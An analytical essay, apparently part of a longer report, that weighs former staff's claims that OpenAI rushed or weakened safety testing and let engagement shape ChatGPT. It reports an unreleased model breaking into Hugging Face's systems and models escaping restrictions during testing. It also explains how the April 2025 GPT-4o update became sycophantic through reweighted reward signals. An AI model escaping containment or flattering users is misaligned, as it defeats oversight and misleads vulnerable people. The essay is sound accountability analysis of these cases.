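Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests so that OpenAI could meet a May launch date set by its leaders. They spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One of them complained that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and said, "We basically failed at the process." The word "we" suggests that this person took part in the process, though the Post did not give the person's job.

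Neither of the two former employees the Post named, Leike and Saunders, described the tests, though they are often cited as witnesses to the same events. Leike was still at OpenAI in May, but he led a different team, and his posts are about safety culture in general. Saunders had said in a podcast interview that he noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He resigned in February, so he must have formed that view from earlier products. His account makes the story about GPT-4o more believable but doesn't confirm any of it.

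The motives of anonymous accusers are usually hard to judge, but that matters less than usual here because OpenAI confirmed the main fact. A representative of the preparedness team, whom the Post also left unnamed, agreed that the evaluations had taken place in a single week, an embarrassing admission he had no obvious reason to invent. He said that a week was enough to complete them, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. "This (was) just not the best way to do it," he told the paper.

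OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. She cited extensive internal and external testing and said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them.

Her statement and the representative's can both be true if cutting a corner means leaving out a test. The Post's sources complained that OpenAI had done all the tests too fast and treated the result as a formality, but none of them alleged that it had left one out.

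The team tried to make a week enough for the tests by preparing early. It scheduled human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the representative. A company that regarded the tests as only for show could have saved that money. Employees also expected GPT-4o to pass, including those who were dismayed by the process.

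But preparation helps more with running tests than with the work that follows, such as investigating an odd result, trying another way to draw out an ability, or arguing about what a score means. The representative acknowledged that the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them. So the hurry affected the reviewers as well as the testers. A pass after one week of testing is also weaker evidence of safety than a pass after a longer effort.

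OpenAI's fallback plan was to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution, and it makes the party invitations somewhat less damning, since the company could expect to have something to launch whatever the results were. But it also shows how firmly the date was fixed. A bad result would have changed which model OpenAI launched, but might not have delayed the launch at all. And the plan could only help if a week was long enough to notice a problem, which the critics doubted.

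GPT-4 had a six-month safety assessment, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Sherwood News. That is much longer than the one week for GPT-4o, but the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The week covers the team's evaluations of GPT-4o under one policy, and the team had already tested an earlier version, whereas six months sounds like the whole period in which people examined GPT-4. A fair comparison would need a list of the tests in each case, with their start and end dates. Test periods were publicly disputed again in 2025, when OpenAI attributed shorter ones to efficiency and automation.

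The Post's report is stronger evidence than Leike's thread that commercial pressure affected safety work, though on a narrower point. OpenAI's leaders chose a launch date, and the testers had to fit their work into the time left before it. The company has admitted that testing was compressed into a week and promised to do better, which is hard to explain if nothing was wrong with the schedule. The length of the test period doesn't show whether the hurry made GPT-4o more dangerous to its users.

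### What William Saunders saw

Saunders repeated his criticism under oath on 17 September 2024, before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The other witnesses included Helen Toner, who had been on OpenAI's board until the crisis of November 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) shows that the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, introduced Saunders as a three-year member of OpenAI's alignment team, which later became the superalignment team.

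In about five minutes of sworn testimony, Saunders described events, made a forecast and gave a general judgement. The oath gave him a strong reason to be truthful about the events, but it does little to make the forecast or the judgement more reliable.

His most specific claim was about security. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) states that for long periods, weaknesses would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get past access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He was an engineer there, so this was within his own experience, and it could be confirmed or refuted from OpenAI's security records. He did not claim that anyone had stolen a model. He also did not describe the weaknesses or give their dates, perhaps because doing so in public would have been irresponsible.

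Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the superalignment team, gives an account consistent with this. He says he wrote a memo about OpenAI's poor protection against espionage, sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and received an official warning for doing so. OpenAI cited a leak of information when it fired him in 2024, but he says someone also told him that the memo was why he was being fired and not just warned. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarizes this account and notes that it is only one side. It still shows that Saunders was not the only member of his team who worried about security. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put products first, since a company can neglect security because it is in a hurry or because it is bad at security.

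Saunders was vaguer about testing. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities, then told the senators that it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He gave no examples in his written or opening statement, and outsiders cannot check this claim without knowing which test fell short, and on which model. The letter that he and Kokotajlo had sent to California a month earlier had at least mentioned India.

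He did give the example of o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days before the hearing. He called it the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and he argued that developers without rigorous tests might miss an ability like that. He had left OpenAI seven months earlier, so he was presumably relying on what the company had made public. The example supports his general argument for testing, but it is odd evidence against OpenAI, which seems to have found and disclosed the ability.

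Saunders told the senators that the superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". He had worked on the team and could speak from experience about its struggles up to February 2024, but the leaders resigned after he did. His wording also covers both Sutskever and Leike, although Sutskever made no such complaint when he left.

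The rest of what Saunders said was prediction and opinion, not evidence of anything OpenAI did. He thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, and he doubted that OpenAI would be ready. He said he resigned because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions on its own. Those are good reasons to leave, and a senator might reasonably give them weight because Saunders had done the work himself.

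Saunders explained his position more clearly to the New York Times than in his testimony. He told the paper he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things to "see what happens" and fixing them later. This is close to a hostile description of what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, so on this point he and the company largely agree about what OpenAI does but disagree about whether it is acceptable. More evidence about past releases would help settle that disagreement only if it showed how many problems OpenAI fixed in time.

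On the wider dispute, Kokotajlo told the Times that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources on guarding against AI's risks. Kokotajlo said Altman agreed but little changed. He is a direct witness to what Altman told him, but OpenAI's budgets would be needed to establish whether its spending changed. In a statement on 4 June 2024, which thezvi reproduces, Kokotajlo wrote that he had joined OpenAI hoping that it would invest much more in safety research as its systems grew more capable, and that it "never made this pivot".

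### The "Right to Warn" letter

On the same day, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked there. Three well-known AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

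The letter, which Saunders later attached to his Senate testimony, is milder and more general than press coverage suggested. The press presented it as insiders accusing OpenAI of recklessness, an accusation Kokotajlo did make in interviews. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public does not, and have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They said that confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling the public, and that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks are not illegal.

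The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding shares or other benefits that a person had already earned.
2. It would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert body.
3. It would let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
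4. It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

The letter mentions no incident, date or model, and it names OpenAI only in the list of signatories. The signatories wrote that companies have a motive to resist oversight and "may be failing" to deal with risks, but not that any company had put a product ahead of safety, so the letter should not be counted as thirteen people testifying to that charge. One signatory, Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic, wrote that he had nothing to warn about at either company and had signed because any lab trying to build AGI should have to earn public trust.

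Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argued that same week that anyone hoping for dramatic revelations would be disappointed, since the only specific allegation Kokotajlo had made to the Times was the Indian test, and Microsoft denied it. It also suggested that the accusations felt thin because the agreements these people had signed might forbid them to say more. Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork, which included a non-disparagement clause, but that would not have freed him to publish the company's confidential documents.

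That explanation is plausible, but it would fit equally well if the signatories had nothing more to tell. Later events give it a little support. Kokotajlo's allegation about GPT-4 in India, the only specific one, had little evidence behind it in June 2024, and Microsoft flatly denied it. By 2026 Microsoft had reportedly confirmed the central fact, so an outsider who dismissed the allegation for lack of proof would have been wrong.

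OpenAI answered the letter with a general statement about its safety record and rigorous debate, and gave Goldman much the same statement two months later. Held also told the Times about an anonymous hotline for staff. A hotline run by the company would meet only part of the second demand, which included regulators and an outside body.

thezvi quotes a more substantial objection from Joshua Achiam, who was then at OpenAI. Achiam thought the spirit of the letter was sensible but called the fourth principle "obviously crazy" because it would let safety staff use their own judgement to disclose confidential information, some of which could be dangerous in itself. He also denied that companies were silencing people. He said staff at the leading labs had always been free to voice worries about AI risk in public, with their leaders' support, and that the only condition was not to share confidential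 information.

Even thezvi, who sympathized with the signatories, thought the fourth demand was a lot to ask. A company can hardly run a research programme if any employee may publish its secrets whenever they feel alarmed enough, and details about a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. The signatories had tried to limit the problem by agreeing that people should first use an internal or official channel, once an adequate one existed.

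But employees who follow Achiam's condition will sound vague however much they know. They are free to say that AI could kill everyone, or that the company is not taking this seriously enough, but not to publish the test schedule, the board's minutes or a rejected request for more time.

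## Steven Adler and the shortening of safety tests in 2025

Steven Adler led safety work for product launches at OpenAI and left near the end of 2024 after four years. He announced his departure on X on 27 January 2025. Nolan (2025) quoted the post at length in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*.

Adler called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, and that the faster labs raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. He was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and wondered whether humanity would last until his retirement. But he did not describe any specific launch, test or decision, and did not immediately answer Fortune's request for details.

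Adler's post is more a criticism of the industry's incentives than an accusation against OpenAI. He described "a really bad equilibrium" in which a lab that wants to be careful still has to speed up, because others can cut corners to catch up with it. He hoped that labs would be candid about the safety regulation needed to stop this. A careful company could face this problem as much as a careless one, so the post does not establish how OpenAI itself behaved.

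Altman illustrated the incentive that same Monday when he said that OpenAI would move up some releases, without saying what would happen to the safety tests. He was responding to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had apparently matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

Adler's later criticism was much easier to check because he compared OpenAI's public promises about testing with its public reports of what it tested. He had left OpenAI before the disputed tests of 2025, but that hardly matters, since anyone can make the same comparison.

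### From months to days

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety tests. Staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test the newest models, down from several months in the past. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that it had become less thorough, and sources blamed "competitive pressures". Goldbach (2025) reproduced the report in a blog post, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

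One of them was testing o3, OpenAI's model for complex reasoning, which the company hoped to release as early as the following week. This person called the hurry "reckless" and complained that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into their work.

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeated the main finding but attributed it to the Financial Times, so it is not independent confirmation. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is a better second source. According to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, METR wrote that it had "relatively little time" with o3 before the release, and less than it had with o1, an earlier reasoning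 model.

| Model | Who had the time | Time reported | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Testers before release | Six months | Unnamed people, to the Financial Times |
| "Latest" models in early 2025, not named | Staff and outside groups | Days, against several months before | The Financial Times |
| o3 (2025) | Some testers | Less than a week | Unnamed people, to the Financial Times |
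| o3 (2025) | METR | "Relatively little", and less than for o1 | METR's own statement, in TechTwisted |

The table supports the claim that safety tests got shorter, but it doesn't establish by how much. The figure for o3 covers only some testers, so others may have had longer, and the Financial Times warned that the release date could still change. METR can vouch only for its own access, and a company might give outsiders a model late but let its own staff test it for weeks. Short testing periods also began before 2025, since OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it had squeezed GPT-4o's evaluations into one week.

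### The promise to test specially trained versions

Adler's own complaint was about which tests OpenAI ran. The company had made an unusually strong promise in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the original version of its policy on dangerous capabilities. Besides testing its models with well-designed prompts, it would test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of specialized examples. For instance, testers would train a model on virology before checking whether it could help make a virus more transmissible.

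Testers find more this way for two reasons. First, a model sold to the public has learned to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal gets the same score whether or not the model could have answered. Second, the model may have picked up relevant knowledge in training without being good at applying it to the task in the test. Extra practice can bring that ability out, much as a chemist does better on an unfamiliar exam after a week with past papers.

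Suppose OpenAI treats a score of 50 on a biology test as a warning sign (the numbers here are invented). The ordinary model scores 35 and passes, but after fine-tuning it scores 55. The first score reflects what a casual user would get from the model, while the second is closer to what a determined expert could get. The second score also gives OpenAI some warning of what its next model might do without special training.

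Adler was holding OpenAI to much the same argument it had made in 2023. The company wrote then that fine-tuning might "better elicit" a model's capabilities and that it wanted to test against the worst case it knew of.

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler called OpenAI's vision "truly laudable" and noted that no other company had committed to as much. But he could not tell from the public reports whether OpenAI was doing what it had promised. In a comment under the post, Kokotajlo recalled warning colleagues in 2022 that dangerous-capability tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. He wrote that everyone had agreed and expected to reach that point eventually.

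He presumably meant that a weak test can do harm by reassuring people. That is a fair worry, but "worse than useless" seems too strong to me as a general description, because developers still learn something when a model fails badly at even the easy version of a test.

The published results fit Adler's suspicion. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done only limited fine-tuning of this kind, on an older, less capable model, and had never reported how o1 or o3-mini would score after it. The Decoder added that in the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI said only that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning.

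OpenAI may still have run the tests without publishing the results. Adler allowed for this when he told the Financial Times that "if" the company was not following through, the public deserved to know. OpenAI could have ended the argument by saying that it had fine-tuned o1 and tested the result. Instead, it said that there was no agreed recipe for such tests, and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do and its reports were transparent about them. This reply defends OpenAI's choice of method, but the company had already promised to use a specific one.

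Cost is a likely reason for holding back. People familiar with these tests told the paper that the work required outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power. These resources are also useful for building products, but the sources did not say that OpenAI had moved any of them from testing to product development.

### Tests on versions the public never got

Another complaint was that OpenAI tested one version of a model and released a different one. During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Testing a checkpoint while training continues gives testers more time, but the company may improve the model after saving that checkpoint. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that this was "bad practice".

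OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* disclosed that the versions tested included a "near-final" checkpoint, and warned that exact performance might vary with the final parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and later updates. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched.

The o1 release is harder for OpenAI to defend. According to *The o1 system card is not about o1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most of the test data in the card described an older model, not the o1 that OpenAI released or the more powerful o1 pro. The post made an exception for the reports from outside testers.

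How much this matters depends on what changed between the versions. A small adjustment to a model's tone is unlikely to improve its knowledge of virology, but further training on hard scientific reasoning might. OpenAI could settle the question with little effort by rerunning its automated tests on the released version and publishing both sets of scores, which should be nearly the same if the two models really are basically identical.

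### Did automation make the tests faster or thinner?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. It did not deny that its tests had become shorter. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are."

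This could well be true. GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods, while o3's testers could start with existing questions and grading tools. Once experts have spent months writing a set of biology questions, testers can run it on the next model overnight.

Testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into their work, which poses a problem for OpenAI's answer. If the delay came from building the tests, automation would remove most of it. But if testers had to explore the model for two months before anyone thought of trying the right thing, an automated suite would not help much with a new model's new abilities, because it contains only tests that somebody has already thought of. The Financial Times' source did not say what caused the delay.

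OpenAI could check its efficiency claim by running its 2025 tests on the original GPT-4. If the tests found within days what people had needed two months to discover, the claim would look strong. Outsiders could do a similar check on o3 by having a new group of experts study it for several months and counting the dangerous abilities that the quick tests missed.

Neither experiment would show a company's priorities, though, because a company can rush its tests for a launch and get lucky. A refusal to allow more testing time when asked would be better evidence.

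The quality of automated tests is especially important under OpenAI's current rules, the 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI runs these tests on every covered model before release, using "proxies", or tasks that stand in for the real danger. It adds slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by experts, when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. If the automated scores stay below their warning levels, the group may conclude that the model is not High or Critical without asking for more tests. An automated test that misses a danger could therefore also prevent the closer examination that would have found it.

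The group can still order a closer look. Outsiders would learn more from a record of how often a closer look overturned an automated result than from the number of days spent on testing.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommended earlier testing and better forecasts of what models will be able to do, "instead of more pre-deployment testing", because a powerful model can endanger the public while a company is still developing it or using it internally. On this view, a week of final tests might be fine if OpenAI had already been testing the model for months during training.

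This is in tension with the complaint about checkpoints, because early tests are necessarily run on an unfinished model. A developer can address both concerns by doing the slow work early and then repeating the quick tests on the version it releases. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test before, during and after training, and whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. A fair comparison of GPT-4 with o3 should therefore include the dates of the tests run during training.

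### The new rules of April 2025

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, within days of the Financial Times report. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new version as stricter, with "stronger requirements" for reducing risks sufficiently. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided, and that several praised the clearer risk categories and the attention to newer threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

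Adler wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Fortune also quoted him as "overall happy" with the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and was not strictly required.

The texts support his criticism. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions without limiting this to certain kinds of release. In 2025 it wrote that testers should approximate what an attacker could get out of the model with the access they would have, and gave "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" as an example. (The weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can train it further.) The change log described this as giving "more detail" on the company's approach. That description is accurate but incomplete, and a reader could easily miss that OpenAI had narrowed its promise.

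Testers still use a version of the model that rarely refuses, which addresses one of the two reasons for fine-tuning, but OpenAI dropped its firm commitment to specialized training. OpenAI can reasonably argue that someone who reaches a model only through ChatGPT can't retrain it. But a thief who stole the weights could, and Saunders had testified about OpenAI's weak security only seven months earlier. The new wording also doesn't excuse the gaps for o1 and o3-mini, because OpenAI released both while the 2023 promise was in force.

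OpenAI did run such tests, as its new rules suggested, before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b later in 2025. It also brought in an outside organization, METR, to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's terms, a recommendation was in scope only if the company could carry it out within 14 business days (about three weeks), using data it could obtain. METR called this scope "intentionally narrow".

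Outside checks also became more conditional. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, as often as the Safety Advisory Group decided or when company leaders or the board asked. In 2025 it said it would work with outside evaluators if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

### What happens if a rival goes first

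The new framework also has a clause on competitors, which the 2023 version lacked. OpenAI wrote that another developer might release a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI could "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, it might adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
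- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back up that claim.

The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model inconvenience its users and may prevent very little harm. This argument is strongest when the two models are about equally dangerous and equally easy to get, and weaker if OpenAI's model is better or has far more users.

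Adler had described the danger in this reasoning three months earlier, when he wrote that one lab cutting corners pushes all the others to speed up. OpenAI recognized the problem and wrote that it would keep its safeguards above the other developer's level "to avoid a race to the bottom". But this requires little of OpenAI if the other developer has almost no safeguards. A third developer with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's weakened safeguards and set its own just above them, or drop straight to the lowest level in the range.

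The clause concerns safeguards and does not allow OpenAI to skip or shorten the tests that establish how dangerous a model is, which makes it narrower than some descriptions suggest. OpenAI decides whether the first condition is met, but outsiders can check whether it has made a public acknowledgement. The clause is evidence that OpenAI planned for competition to influence its safety rules, though OpenAI would have to use it to show that competition had lowered them.

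The day after the new framework came out, Adler used his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, to propose a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI, with the motto "Safety shouldn't put you behind". The rule would apply to every developer, so none would lose its place in the race by testing properly. However, a company could wait out the required weeks without testing thoroughly, and some laboratory studies would need longer than any period that developers would accept.

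### Test periods and the models of 2026

The Financial Times' figures end with o3, so they can't show whether OpenAI's test periods have grown or shrunk since. Capability ratings, such as those in the GPT-5.6 System Card, can't show this either, because a developer can rate a model High after two days of testing or after two months. Comparing later models with GPT-4 and o3 would require knowing when testers first had each model, which version they had, and when OpenAI released it.

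OpenAI paused training in August 2026, which shows that safety concerns could slow the company down. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also changed several safety practices that month, partly because one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents in which models from frontier labs escaped their restrictions during testing. Longer testing before release would not have prevented that kind of harm, and might have created more opportunities for it without better containment.

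## Adler and Zoë Hitzig on erotica, advertising and user engagement

Six months after he accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its safety commitments, Adler turned from tests for catastrophic risk to how ChatGPT treats ordinary users. Hitzig raised a related concern in February 2026, when she resigned over advertising. Both worried that OpenAI would shape the product to increase use and revenue at the expense of the people using it.

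### Adler on the return of erotica

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults. In a post that Romero (2025) quotes, he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, but had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools. He also promised a version that would have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o and could respond "in a very human-like way" to users who wanted that.

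Adler replied later that month in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. In spring 2021 he led OpenAI's product safety team, which discovered that a prominent customer's text role-playing game, built on OpenAI's models, kept producing sexual stories. Some involved children or violent abductions, and sometimes the AI started these stories. One analysis classed more than 30 percent of players' conversations as "explicitly lewd". After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models.

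Adler worried about how intensely some users become attached to chatbots, not about erotica as such. He thought volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. In 2021 OpenAI had no good tools for managing this. Altman now said it did, but Adler complained that Altman had offered little evidence. He asked OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety data.

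Adler had left OpenAI about eleven months before the announcement, so he could not know how well the new tools worked. This hardly weakens his request for evidence, since the public knew even less.

Altman compared the plan to R-rated films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He said that erotica was just one example of giving adults more freedom and that the company was not retreating from its mental-health safeguards (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI told the magazine that it was building a system to predict users' ages and would treat anyone whose age it could not confirm as under 18. This is a reasonable answer to fears about children, but it does not help the adults in distress whom Adler was mainly worried about, because they would pass an age check.

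Altman also knew that the feature might be good for business. Two months before the announcement, an interviewer told him that sexual content seemed likely to increase the time people spent with a chatbot. "Apparently, it does," he replied, according to 404 Media. The exchange does not show that he approved the plan for that reason.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI published some of the missing evidence on 27 October, thirteen days after Altman's post. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress and how much the model's answers had improved. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad responses, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and then measured real conversations against them.

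| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Drop in poor responses in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Drop in poor responses as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 80% | 42% |

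These small percentages represent many people because ChatGPT is so widely used. A few months later, Hitzig put its users at 800 million a week. On that figure, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI warned that its detection system produces false alarms, which matter a lot when what it measures is rare. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes alone would come to about 0.05 percent of users, most of the 0.07 percent in the first row. The system can also miss people, so the true number could be higher or lower.

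Adler, whose essay appeared the same week, called the release a small step and objected that OpenAI had left out earlier figures. He was right that the estimates of distress cannot show a trend. If 0.15 percent of users showed signs of suicidal planning in October, an outsider cannot tell whether the share in spring was twice or half that. OpenAI also cautioned that future figures might not be comparable because its methods would change. The figures also do not show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, eased it, or was only where people mentioned it.

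The evidence that the model's answers improved is better, because OpenAI compared newer and older versions. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found clearly fewer bad ones from the newer version, although reviewers agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI's automated tests showed a larger improvement, with the share of acceptable answers in hard mental health conversations rising from 27 percent for the previous GPT-5 to 92 percent for the new one.

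That jump probably overstates the change most users would have noticed. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explained that it had built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so an older model would be expected to score poorly on them. The company also said that the error rates did not represent average conversations.

One of the tests labels the improved model "gpt-5-oct-3", which suggests that OpenAI had it ready before Altman's announcement, so he may have had good grounds for his claim when he made it. But the published tests covered crises and emotional reliance, not erotic conversations. Teaching a model to recognize a suicidal user is valuable, but it doesn't show how months of sexual role-play with a human-like persona would affect someone prone to attachment.

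### The update that flattered users

Adler's distrust came partly from an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

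During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores its chat models' answers using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights of training signals can make a model flatter users even if nobody intended it. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for three quarters of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.25 to 6.75. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training will push the model towards flattery.

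Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's own rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but OpenAI's release process included no test for it.

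Despite its testers' unease, OpenAI launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting favourable results from automated tests and A/B tests override the human testers' concerns.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good, and it added sycophancy tests to its release process. Adler wrote that such a test could cost less than $10 in computing power. Designing a good test and deciding what score is too high would cost more,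 but expense is still a poor explanation for not having one.

This episode is much stronger evidence that OpenAI let popularity shape its product than Altman's remark about time spent is, because OpenAI itself described the decision. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI knowingly sacrificed safety. The testers who objected were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody is reported to have warned that the update could hurt people. OpenAI did not mention a launch deadline or revenue target. It instead described a review process that treated flattery as a matter of taste. The safety checks that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so an update that was bad for vulnerable users could pass them.

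Both sides of the argument about iterative deployment can cite the episode. OpenAI learned from real use within days and reversed the change, much as its theory predicts. But it did so by trying the update on its users, by its own estimate 500 million people a week, after its own testers had already noticed that something was off.

### What became of the erotica plan

OpenAI first expected to launch "adult mode" in December 2025. That month Altman declared a "code red" and told teams to focus on ChatGPT's core until the first quarter of 2026, according to Shrivastava in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. In March OpenAI postponed adult mode again. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.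 Some adults were also complaining that the age-prediction system OpenAI had introduced in January misclassified them as teenagers.

Later in March, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, linked the decision to the company's shift towards business products and away from what it called "side quests". Investors had also been nervous after users of xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by generating sexualized images of real people, including minors.

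Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, also objected to adult mode, and the company later fired her. OpenAI attributes her dismissal to a sex discrimination allegation, which she denies, and says it had nothing to do with her objection. The public record does not show which account is right.

By September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI did not do what Adler had warned against, but it mostly gave business reasons for holding back. Commercial pressure seems to have encouraged caution in this case, at least by the end.

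### Hitzig's argument about advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on Monday 9 February 2026, and Hitzig resigned the same day. An economist and poet, she had spent two years at the company helping to shape how it built and priced its models, according to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026). Her New York Times essay appeared that Wednesday. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* contrasted her concrete complaint with the vaguer warning of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic the same week.

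In her essay, as reprinted by DT Next, Hitzig accepted ads in principle but objected to basing them on what people tell ChatGPT. Users have told it about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no agenda. She called the result an unprecedented "archive of human candor" and argued that advertising built on it could manipulate people in ways nobody yet understands well enough to prevent.

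Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its published rules. She worried about later versions, because a company that earns money from ads has a reason to keep people engaged and to loosen any rule that gets in the way. Her main claim is therefore a forecast, and the fact that OpenAI has started advertising does not show that it will come true.

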